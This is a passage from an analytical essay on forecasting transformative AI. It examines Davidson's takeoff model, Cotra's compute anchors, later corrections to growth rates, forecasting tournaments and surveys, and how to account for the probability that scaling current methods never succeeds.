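|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |
| 90% | 10× | 1,000× |

These immediate effects shrink as the easier discoveries run out. In the simulations, AI's help cuts by a factor of about 2.5 the time it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100%.

A short calculation gives the same factor. Let u be the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do, and suppose u would fall at a constant speed if AI did no research. If AI's help multiplies that speed by 1 / u, then u takes f² / 2 units of time to fall from f to zero instead of f, which is 2 / f times as fast. Takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks, so f is 0.8 and the factor is 2.5. Davidson's best-guess takeoff falls from about 12 years to about five.

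### Limits on spending, chips and software

The loop cannot run forever, because Davidson limits each input. The world spends at most 10% of its output on computation, and a single training run uses at most a tenth of that, which is about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion in today's economy. Cotra's limit was about a quarter of that share. Spending on chip research cannot exceed 1% of world output.

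Software efficiency and FLOP per dollar have ceilings too. Research yields less as either approaches its ceiling, and for chips the yield falls toward zero near the physical limits. Effective compute therefore levels off, and a simulation whose sampled requirement for AGI is above that level never reaches AGI, however many AI researchers it has.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that progress goes to infinity in simplified models of an intelligence explosion, but in reality software, chip design and chip production all have limits. Diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches those limits.

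Davidson gives about a 65% chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But he is describing research done by AGIs, so the speedup comes after the requirement for AGI has been met. It affects how soon superintelligence follows, but not the simulations that never reach AGI.

### Requirements that the simulations never meet

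Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the software Epoch AI wrote for the project and the 10,000 sets of inputs behind the main results. Each simulation draws its AGI requirement from Cotra's distribution, raised by one order of magnitude. Davidson also cut the catch-all, Cotra's probability that AI needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. The footnote recording the cut doesn't explain it. The new figure is close to the 3% for 2100 in the copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

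In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, 89% of simulations reach full automation before 2100. Half reach it by 2043 and 80% by 2070. If none of the 4% in the catch-all reaches it in time, at least seven of the remaining 11 percentage points come from requirements that are finite but exceed the model's limits or take too long to reach. Such requirements would then account for most of the probability of no arrival, as they do in Cotra's forecast.

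Cutting the probability from 10% to 4% noticeably changes the later dates. The next table applies other probabilities that transformative AI never arrives to Davidson's results, assuming that his own probability of this is 4%.

| Never probability | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 83% | 93% |
| 4% (Davidson) | 50% | 80% | 89% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 75% | 83% |
| 25% | 39% | 62% | 70% |

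With Cotra's 10%, the median would be two or three years later and the forecast for 2100 would fall by about six percentage points. Part of the difference between her forecast and his therefore comes from a changed judgement about whether scaling works at all, and the rest comes from AI's help with research.

Davidson also ran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, for readers who find 10^36 too high. The median date for AGI moves to 2034, and 90% of simulations reach it by 2055. The share that don't reach it by 2100 falls to between 1% and 10%. This variant assumes that AGI takes less compute, but it adds no evidence about the possibility that no amount is enough.

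### Takeoff speeds "conditional on AGI by 2100"

Davidson's best-known results are estimates of how long takeoff will last, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He measures takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of tasks and being able to do all of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than three, and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten.

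These probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving, so the chance of a fast takeoff this century is each one multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives at all. With the 89% from the simulations, 25%, 50% and 80% become 22%, 45% and 71%. For a reader who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI never arrives, they become about 17%, 35% and 56%.

The condition also makes takeoff look faster than it would if the simulations ran for longer. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years out of the model unless AGI required at least 10^38 FLOP, and worlds with such high requirements are the most likely to be left out because they miss AGI by 2100.

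By 2100, at least 90% of simulations reach AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work, and 89% reach full automation. So in at least 1% of simulations, AI systems worth trillions of dollars a year exist by 2100 but AGI does not. These simulations have no takeoff length because the takeoff starts but does not finish. They are among the most interesting for anyone who expects current methods to stall partway.

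Conditioning also moves the median date earlier, from 2043 to about 2041. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, and a takeoff of 3.6 years conditional on AGI before 2100. Such a condition can only make the median earlier, so the 2045 figure must come from another run of the model.

### A model that assumes the paradigm works

Davidson's central assumption is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. In this framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling current approaches, without discovering a new algorithmic paradigm.

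The framework therefore cannot represent the failure of the current paradigm. The closest it comes is the 4% probability it gives to requirements beyond evolution. Davidson lists the need for new paradigms and for high-quality data among the factors the model leaves out. He treats them as reasons takeoff might be slower, though someone who thinks current methods lack an essential ingredient would see them as reasons it might never finish.

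The assumption has held up well so far. The largest change in AI methods since 2023 has been letting models use far more computation while they work on a problem, and Davidson's model allows for this. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought that letting models think for longer could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Astral Codex Ten counts this change as one of only two kinks in the recent history of AI and doubts that it is a new paradigm.

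A harder objection to answer is that the most difficult tasks may account for nearly all of the compute requirement. AI might learn to do 20%, 50% or even 90% of cognitive work with little compute, because much of that work resembles its training data or gives quick feedback. The remaining tasks might need years of experience for each attempt, or an ability to learn new skills that gradient descent does not produce. AI's success at most tasks would then be weak evidence of how far it was from doing the rest.

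Davidson's own report contains the basis for this objection. If AI could learn some tasks from one-second attempts but needed year-long attempts for the others, the gap would be more than seven orders of magnitude. His main estimate uses the requirement for AGI to limit the size of the gap, but in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, he suggests starting from the size of the gap and inferring a higher requirement.

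The effect of a wider gap depends on which end is held fixed. The model fixes the AGI requirement at 10^36 FLOP, so a wider gap brings AGI forward because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help. People who raise the objection accept that AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP but move the requirement for the last tasks up to 10^40 or to infinity, which delays AGI or rules it out.

Davidson replies that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up research and attract so much investment that AI could soon do the remaining 10% too. This is convincing if the requirement for automating those last tasks is finite. By his formula, automating 90% of research tasks would speed up research between 10 and 1,000 times for a while, enough to bring a requirement several orders of magnitude higher within reach.

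If no amount of compute would let current methods do the last tasks, extra compute is useless, but AI systems that write code and run experiments could still help people look for a different method. In the formula from the first section, this raises H(t), the chance that another approach succeeds by year t in worlds where current methods fail. If the never probability is 25% and AI's help raises H for 2050 from 10% to 30%, the forecast for 2050 rises by five points. Davidson's model leaves out this effect because it counts all progress in algorithms as a multiple of compute. The size of the effect depends on whether finding a new paradigm is mostly work that AI can already do, which nobody has measured.

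### The error in algorithmic progress

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with later data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that he found effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Growth in physical compute contributed a factor of about 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of about three.

The 3.6 for the forecasters is probably too high. Crox's comparison put the model's rate at about 2.5-fold and the actual rate at about 12-fold. Davidson's full report puts Cotra's rate at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.3-fold.

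On either set of figures, most of the error comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise directly for a goal that nobody had reached. She also thought that such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

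Davidson followed her. He noted that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he chose 2.5 years to be cautious. He estimated that a shorter doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

Later research showed that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2020, researchers had found most of the large savings on an easy task like matching AlexNet, but there was much more left to find at the frontier. Small errors in a growth rate also compound quickly. Over six years, algorithmic efficiency grows about 5-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and about 730-fold if it triples every year.

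Crox's version of Davidson's model reaches full automation in late 2034 if only the growth rates are corrected upward. Crox also cut the compute requirement, from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32 with 2022 algorithms. Both changes together give late 2028 in the central run, and a mean of about 2030 once more cautious and more aggressive scenarios are included. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date for AGI to the corrected growth rates, but it also depends on the lower compute requirement.

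The lower requirement is based on what AI could already do. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, which had an effective compute of around 10^27 FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so full automation would require a little over five orders of magnitude more than those systems had.

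This second correction is much less secure than the first. Epoch AI measured the growth rates, but the 2.5% is a judgement, and extrapolating from 2.5% to 100% depends on the shape of a curve that Davidson drew from weak evidence. If the hardest tasks account for most of the compute, a reading taken at 2.5% gives almost no evidence about where the curve ends. The correction also replaces a wide distribution with a single finite number, which leaves no room for a probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI.

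### What faster growth can and cannot change

Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table shows when effective compute, growing from that level at each rate, would reach several requirements without further help from AI.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 (Davidson's 20% of tasks) | 2030 | 2028 |
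| 10^36 (Davidson's median for AGI) | 2038 | 2032 |
| 10^41 (Cotra's Evolution Anchor) | 2047 | 2037 |
| No amount is enough | never | never |

The lower rows again assume growth that only enormous spending could sustain. Faster growth saves two years on the lowest requirement, ten on the Evolution Anchor and none in the last row.

As growth speeds up, the never probability makes up more of the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by a given date. Suppose that G, the forecast if some amount of compute is enough, is 60% for 2050, and the never probability is 10%. The full forecast is then 54%, and the never probability accounts for 10 of the remaining 46 points, or about a fifth. If faster growth raises G to 95%, the full forecast becomes 85.5%, and the same 10 points are more than two thirds of the remainder. In 2020, people who disagreed about dates could mostly argue about chips, budgets and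 biological anchors. A forecaster who accepts Crox's growth rates has fewer reasons to expect AGI after 2050, and the main one left is that current methods might fail.

It is too early to test Davidson's requirement against the growth data. With algorithms improving threefold each year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's reported 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 140 times below his threshold for 20% of tasks, a gap that would take about two years to close at the recent rate.

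### The AI Futures Project: task length in place of compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given 90% odds that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the timelines forecast behind the scenario, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others estimate when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

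The AI Futures Project's forecast uses two methods. One uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. It extends the trend until AI can handle tasks as long as a superhuman coder would need to. The other starts from the date when AI masters an existing benchmark and adds time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and real engineering work. Both methods let progress speed up as AI contributes more to research, and neither uses a distribution over compute requirements.

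The required task length has the same role as the compute requirement in Cotra's and Davidson's models, and it is also a guess. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that AI could begin serious self-improvement at a task length of a few weeks to a few months, but warns that the figure might be quite different on METR's scale. METR's latest measurement for public models is up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If three working weeks is 120 hours and three working months is 500, AI would need two to four more doublings, which would take roughly eight to 15 months at that rate.

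A forecast like this gives a nonzero probability of never reaching the required task length only if the curve can flatten out below that length. Extending a trend cannot produce such a plateau, so the forecaster has to assume it separately. If the doubling time is constant, AI eventually reaches any finite task length. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the whole infinite series takes ten times as long as the first doubling, so with a first doubling of 3.6 months, AI would reach every task length within three years. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, AI still reaches any given length, but later.

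A simulation can still fail to reach the milestone by the last year shown if it draws slow growth, a long required task length and large gaps between benchmarks and real work. As in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, such a simulation would reach the milestone later if it ran for more years.

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for doubts about their models in separate all-things-considered forecasts, which put the superhuman coder later than the models did. The adjustment combines every kind of delay, so a reader cannot tell how much of it reflects the possibility that the current paradigm stalls.

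In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast with a new model that again includes effective compute. In this model, more compute and better algorithms let AI do longer tasks until it automates coding completely. AI then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

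Because task length now depends on compute and research effort, progress slows when their growth slows, and the predicted arrival can be much later. This is an improvement on extending a trend without regard to its causes. But more effective compute still always lets AI complete longer tasks, just as it always produces more automation in Davidson's model, so neither model can represent a stall that no amount of compute can overcome.

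Automated coding is also an easier target than transformative AI. Programs can check code automatically, which gives AI systems plentiful feedback to learn from, so current methods might succeed at coding but fail at work that offers little feedback. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance that scaling never automates coding at 5% and the chance that it never produces transformative AI at 20%.

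## Forecasters who doubt the compute models themselves

All the forecasts so far come from people who thought a compute model was worth building. Other forecasters give such models little weight, and their probabilities of transformative AI are often far lower. They may assign a large probability to scaling never reaching it, but they may also be using a stricter definition, expecting obstacles unrelated to compute, or answering quickly.

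### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had accurately forecast shorter-run questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

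Three questions were similar to inputs of the compute models: the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computation, and the efficiency of training an image-recognition network. The organisers did not ask how much compute transformative AI would need, so Hadshar kept the compute requirements of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which come from the prediction errors of language models, and replaced only its figures for spending and algorithmic progress.

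The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI at the time assumed 34% to 91%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070 and a median date of 2065. With the experts' inputs, it gave a 65% chance and a median of 2052, and with Epoch AI's own inputs, a 76% chance and a median of 2036.

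Cotra's model produced lower probabilities of transformative AI when run with the superforecasters' inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with a median arrival date around 2090. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years for both. The most pessimistic inputs in their range gave 31% by 2100 and the most optimistic gave 71%.

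After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 3.75%, and the experts' answer was 16%.

### If the whole gap were doubt about the model

Suppose a forecaster gives the model a probability w of being right and thinks transformative AI has no chance by 2070 if the model is wrong. Her direct answer is then the weight w times the model's output. The superforecasters' weight on the Direct Approach would be 3.75 / 53, or about 7%, and the experts' would be 16 / 65, or about 25%. The superforecasters' weight on Cotra's model would be 3.75 / 35, or about 11%.

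These weights are upper limits. A superforecaster who allowed a 2% chance of transformative AI by some route outside the model would have to give the Direct Approach a weight of only about 3%.

If the Direct Approach figures are read as probabilities that scaling never reaches transformative AI, they are 93% and 75%. Cotra did not see how anyone could defend 50%. The tournament participants' answers to other questions about advanced AI are inconsistent with anything like 93%.

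### Three definitions of success

The survey defined transformative AI as a rise in world output of more than 15% above the highest previous year's. An economy growing at that rate doubles in five years. The Direct Approach forecasts an earlier event, AI reaching human level at a transformative task. A forecaster can accept the model and still expect regulation, slow adoption and shortages of physical equipment to keep growth below 15%.

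The organisers also asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. During the tournament, they asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. The table shows each answer divided by the Direct Approach's probability for the same year.

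| Question | Superforecasters | Implied weight | Experts | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output up more than 15%, by 2070 | 3.75% | 7% | 16% | 25% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 54% | 45.5% | 93% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | over 100% | 85% | over 100% |

In the last row, the forecasters' probability of AGI is higher than the model's probability of transformative AI, so the ratio can't be a weight. Superforecasters who think AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2100 can assign at most a 25% chance to no method ever producing it. They could still believe that present methods will fail, but only if they expect researchers to find something better.

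Only between 27 and 32 of the survey's 78 superforecasters, and between 12 and 15 of its about 58 experts, answered the Bostrom question. A difference in who answered doesn't explain the gap, though. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered both questions gave Bostrom's affirmation by 2100 a 74.9% chance.

### Answers without incentives

Survey participants received no reward for accuracy and did not discuss their answers. Some of the results are incoherent. Superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. Experts gave 16% and 10% for the same periods. About 36% of experts put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 61% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

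Low effort probably explains some of the experts' inconsistency, but not the superforecasters' low figure. The superforecasters also answered the question about growth by 2100 during the tournament, with incentives and months of discussion, and their median was 2.75%, so they seem to have meant it. Their main doubt was that AI would make the economy grow that fast.

### The teams' reasons

Several teams noted in their written explanations that many experts expect AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough beyond larger deep learning models. One wrote that current research "is a dead end for AGI". Another objected that Cotra's method assumes no major bottleneck lies ahead. It argued that earlier approaches to machine learning also improved quickly until they reached their limits, and that nobody can tell where the limit is while growth is still fast.

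Forecasters also gave reasons unrelated to whether the methods work. Teams doubted that spending could keep rising, pointed out that most human behaviour is not available as training data, and mentioned legislation and war. One team gave "never" as the late end of its range for the arrival of advanced AI, because it put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%. Several teams distrusted AI experts, whose past predictions had usually been too optimistic.

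Some participants who thought computation would not be enough called the task more complicated, "though not impossible". They expected present methods to fail but other methods to succeed eventually. The teams wrote these explanations for the tournament's questions, so the explanations do not show how the survey's respondents would have divided their doubt about 2070.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts have fared

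Forecasters underestimated AI progress on the questions with known outcomes. In September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared predictions with results on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. An AI system also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%.

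The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 probably cost more than $40 million to train in 2022, before the tournament closed. Spending that grew 11% a year from $35 million would reach $1 billion in about 2056. Under Epoch AI's later assumption of roughly threefold growth a year, which has fitted the largest runs so far, spending would pass $1 billion in 2026.

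Better inputs widen the gap. With Epoch AI's own inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 76% probability of transformative AI by 2070, which lowers the implied weights on the model to about 5% for superforecasters and 21% for experts. A forecaster who accepts those inputs must either trust the model even less or raise her direct forecast.

The benchmark results are a reason to put more weight on the compute model. Suppose a superforecaster gave the model a 7% weight, and progress this fast was five times as likely if the model was right as if it was wrong. Her weight should now be 27%, and her probability of transformative AI by 2070 about 14%. The factor of five is only an illustration, and benchmark scores are weaker evidence about growth in world output than about AI's abilities.

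The results do not show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. This is mildly encouraging for the compute models, which extend trends in chips, spending and algorithms, but it is not evidence about how much compute transformative AI would require.

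### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts that panellists made in April and May 2026. The forecasts concerned an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters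 also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall median moves to around 2057. The remaining 20%, for no AGI this century, is close to the 22% that Cotra and Barnett each assigned to no transformative AI by 2100, but it also includes cases where AGI exists and most panellists deny it.

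The panel's definition leaves out physical work, so its answers aren't directly comparable with those from 2022. Still, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 then and give it about 40% by 2047 now, so they have probably changed their minds, if the two groups of superforecasters are at all alike. In a cleaner comparison over a shorter period, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel forecast AI's importance in 2040 twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026, using the same ten-point scale, and both experts and superforecasters raised their averages. Experts now give a 35% chance that AI will be more important than electricity by 2040.

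In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, yet experts in the study expected US growth of only around 4% a year. Anyone who shares that view can expect AGI soon and still answer 3.75% to a question about 15% growth.

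### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can also assign some doubt to each of several conditions that must all hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They count AGI as transformative only if, by 2043, AI does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less.

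They estimate the chance of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these estimates. The table groups their five social steps, which are avoiding delays from regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

| Step | By 2043 | Forecast for 2043 if this step were certain | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the needed algorithms | 60% | 0.7% | 85% |
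| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% | not needed |
| Running AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 0.9% | 99% |
| No social delay (five steps) | 38% | 1.1% | 72% |
| All steps | 0.4% | | 41% |

Setting the algorithms step to 100% would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so almost all of the pessimism comes from the other nine steps, which cover cost, learning speed, hardware and society. Setting the steps for cost, learning speed and chip production to 100% instead would raise it to nearly 14%.

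Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe that transformative AGI by 2043 needs a more general kind of learning that nobody had in 2023. As evidence that present methods fall short, they point to self-driving cars, which companies had repeatedly promised too early, and to programs that still could not reproduce the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Even so, they give researchers a 60% chance of inventing this kind of learning by 2043 and an 85% chance by 2100.

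In terms of the formula from the first section, these forecasters put the probability that scaling current methods never reaches transformative AI close to 100%, but they also put H(t), the chance that a different approach succeeds, high. A high probability of "never" for current methods may therefore matter little to someone who expects new methods soon.

The cost step lowers Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast the most, but later evidence has weakened it. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure, though they allow a wide range around this estimate. They infer that running human-level AI on 2023 chips might cost about $1 million an hour, and they expect hardware to improve by a factor of about 100 at most within 15 years. But companies now sell models that complete many software tasks lasting a skilled person a full day,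 for far less than $1 million an hour. For that work at least, AI needs far less computation than their central estimate for the brain suggests.

### Does the multiplication hide other routes?

Multiplying many probabilities below 100% nearly always gives a small number, however likely the outcome. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the problem themselves, using Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each 50%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than Silver thought at the start, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50%.

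They reply that their probabilities are properly conditional. In a world on course for AGI, for example, they expect far more new chip factories than they otherwise would, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war. They also say the steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and the only technology they firmly assume is semiconductor chips. To show the method can produce high numbers, they apply it to 2100 and get 41%.

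The reply answers the charge that the method must always give a tiny number, but it is weaker against the objection that success at one step can make up for failure at another. Very efficient algorithms make AI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips the world needs, and more capable AI can do useful work with worse robots. Suppose an outcome requires the total of five independent scores to be above average. Its probability is 50%, but requiring every score to be above average gives about 3%, because that ignores how a high score can offset a low one.

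The social steps have a related bias, because a war can only lower the forecast, although a war or an arms race might also speed up AI development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allow for trade-offs by considering many levels of compute at the cost and chip steps, but their forecast still requires every step to succeed by the deadline.

In an appendix, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that its 0.4% estimate is less extreme than it looks because failure can happen in so many ways. It lists 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2 / 22, or 9%. It acknowledges that listing two failures and 20 successes would suggest 91%. Forecasters estimating the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI have the same problem, because "scaling fails" would start at a low probability as one entry in a long list but at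 50% as one of two possible outcomes.

### Doubt inside the model or after it

A never probability is part of the model. A forecaster can instead leave the model alone and discount its result. Let M(t) be the model's forecast for year t, w the probability that the model is right, and B(t) a fallback forecast for the case where it is wrong. The final forecast is

w × M(t) + (1 − w) × B(t).

If B is zero at every date, the discount has the same effect as a 1 − w probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI. The tournament weights of 7% and 25% were based on that assumption, but someone can doubt a model without believing that transformative AI is impossible if the model is wrong.

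A reader who gives Cotra's model 70% weight and uses Davidson's 2021 estimates (8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100) for the remaining 30% would forecast a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 61% by 2100. If she used zero in place of Davidson's estimates, her forecast would be 13% by 2036 and 55% by 2100.

The right discount may also depend on the date being forecast. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expects her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI within a few years, because datasets, testing or regulatory compliance could hold up a developer who can already afford the compute. She expects it to understate the chance for distant dates, since other methods will probably exist by then. Between 10 and 50 years ahead, she could not tell which error was larger and used the output as a rough estimate.

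If a compute model includes a probability that no amount of compute is enough, that probability rises each time developers pass another order of magnitude without success, as in Davidson's compute trials. A discount applied to the model's output afterwards stays the same until the forecaster reconsiders it. But some reasons for doubt, such as a possible permanent ban or a badly chosen requirement distribution, don't fit naturally inside a compute model. The clearest approach is to put the chance that no amount of compute is enough inside the model, discount afterwards for what the model omits, and publish both numbers.

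### Counting the same doubt twice

A reader who doesn't know what a forecast already contains can easily discount it twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that no amount of compute is enough. Multiplying a published forecast by 0.75 is correct only if the model's own never probability is zero. Otherwise she should first remove the model's figure, which means multiplying by

(1 − her never probability) / (1 − the model's never probability).

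| Forecast | Never probability inside | Published, by 2100 | Correct figure at 25% | With the doubt counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020 | 10% | 78% | 65% | 59% |
| Davidson 2023 | 4% | 89% | 70% | 67% |
| Direct Approach | 0% | 91% | 68% | does not apply |

In Cotra's model, the mistake turns an intended 25% into an effective 32.5%. A reader who made the same mistake with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, by multiplying again by their 60% for new algorithms, would cut it from 0.4% to 0.24%.

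The Direct Approach gives 53% when run on the tournament superforecasters' inputs, while their direct answer was 3.75%. Averaging the two could count their low expectations for spending twice, because those expectations already lowered the model's result from 76% and probably lowered the direct answer too.

Treating related forecasts as independent can also count the same judgement several times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend moving a combined forecast further towards 0% or 100% when its sources draw on different information. In an example they cite from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ten advisers each tell a president that the chance of success is 70%. The president should believe 70% if the advisers all used the same facts, but should be more confident if each had separate intelligence. The compute forecasts seem closer to the first case, because Davidson's 2023 model took its requirement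 distribution from Cotra, and the tournament version of Cotra's model kept that distribution unchanged.

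## The 2025-2026 dispute over whether AI needs a new paradigm

Several teams in the 2022 tournament noted that many experts expect AGI to need a fundamental breakthrough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI research, published a survey in which about three quarters of respondents held a similar view. Digital Journal reported the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had told the news agency AFP that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI.

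### What the AAAI survey measured

The AAAI (2025) survey, which accompanied a report by a panel of 24 researchers, received answers from 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. When asked about "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people, who probably cared more about the subject than the other respondents.

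The 76% is a share of people, so it doesn't translate directly into a probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI. Someone who gives scaling a 40% chance of success and someone who gives it 2% could both answer "unlikely". The average probability depends on what chance each group of respondents had in mind.

| Average chance of success, the 76% | Average chance of success, the other 24% | Average never probability |
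|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 70% | 76% |

Every row is far above Cotra's 10%, but the respondents were answering a different question. Cotra asked whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough. The survey question didn't specify an amount of compute, and respondents probably pictured budgets that a company might have. A researcher who thinks current methods would produce AGI with 10^38 FLOP should therefore answer "unlikely". Cotra's forecast also includes methods that researchers could design in the next few years, which "current approaches" excludes.

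The question also doesn't cover other methods. A separate 2023 survey asked nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, including authors from AAAI's own conference, when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the result as a 50% chance by 2047. A researcher could accept that date and still think scaling has a 60% chance of never succeeding, and an 80% chance of succeeding by 2047 if it can succeed at all. Scaling then supplies 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 of the 50 percentage points. The other 18 must come from the 60% of cases where scaling fails, so she gives a different method a 30% chance of arriving by 2047 in those cases.

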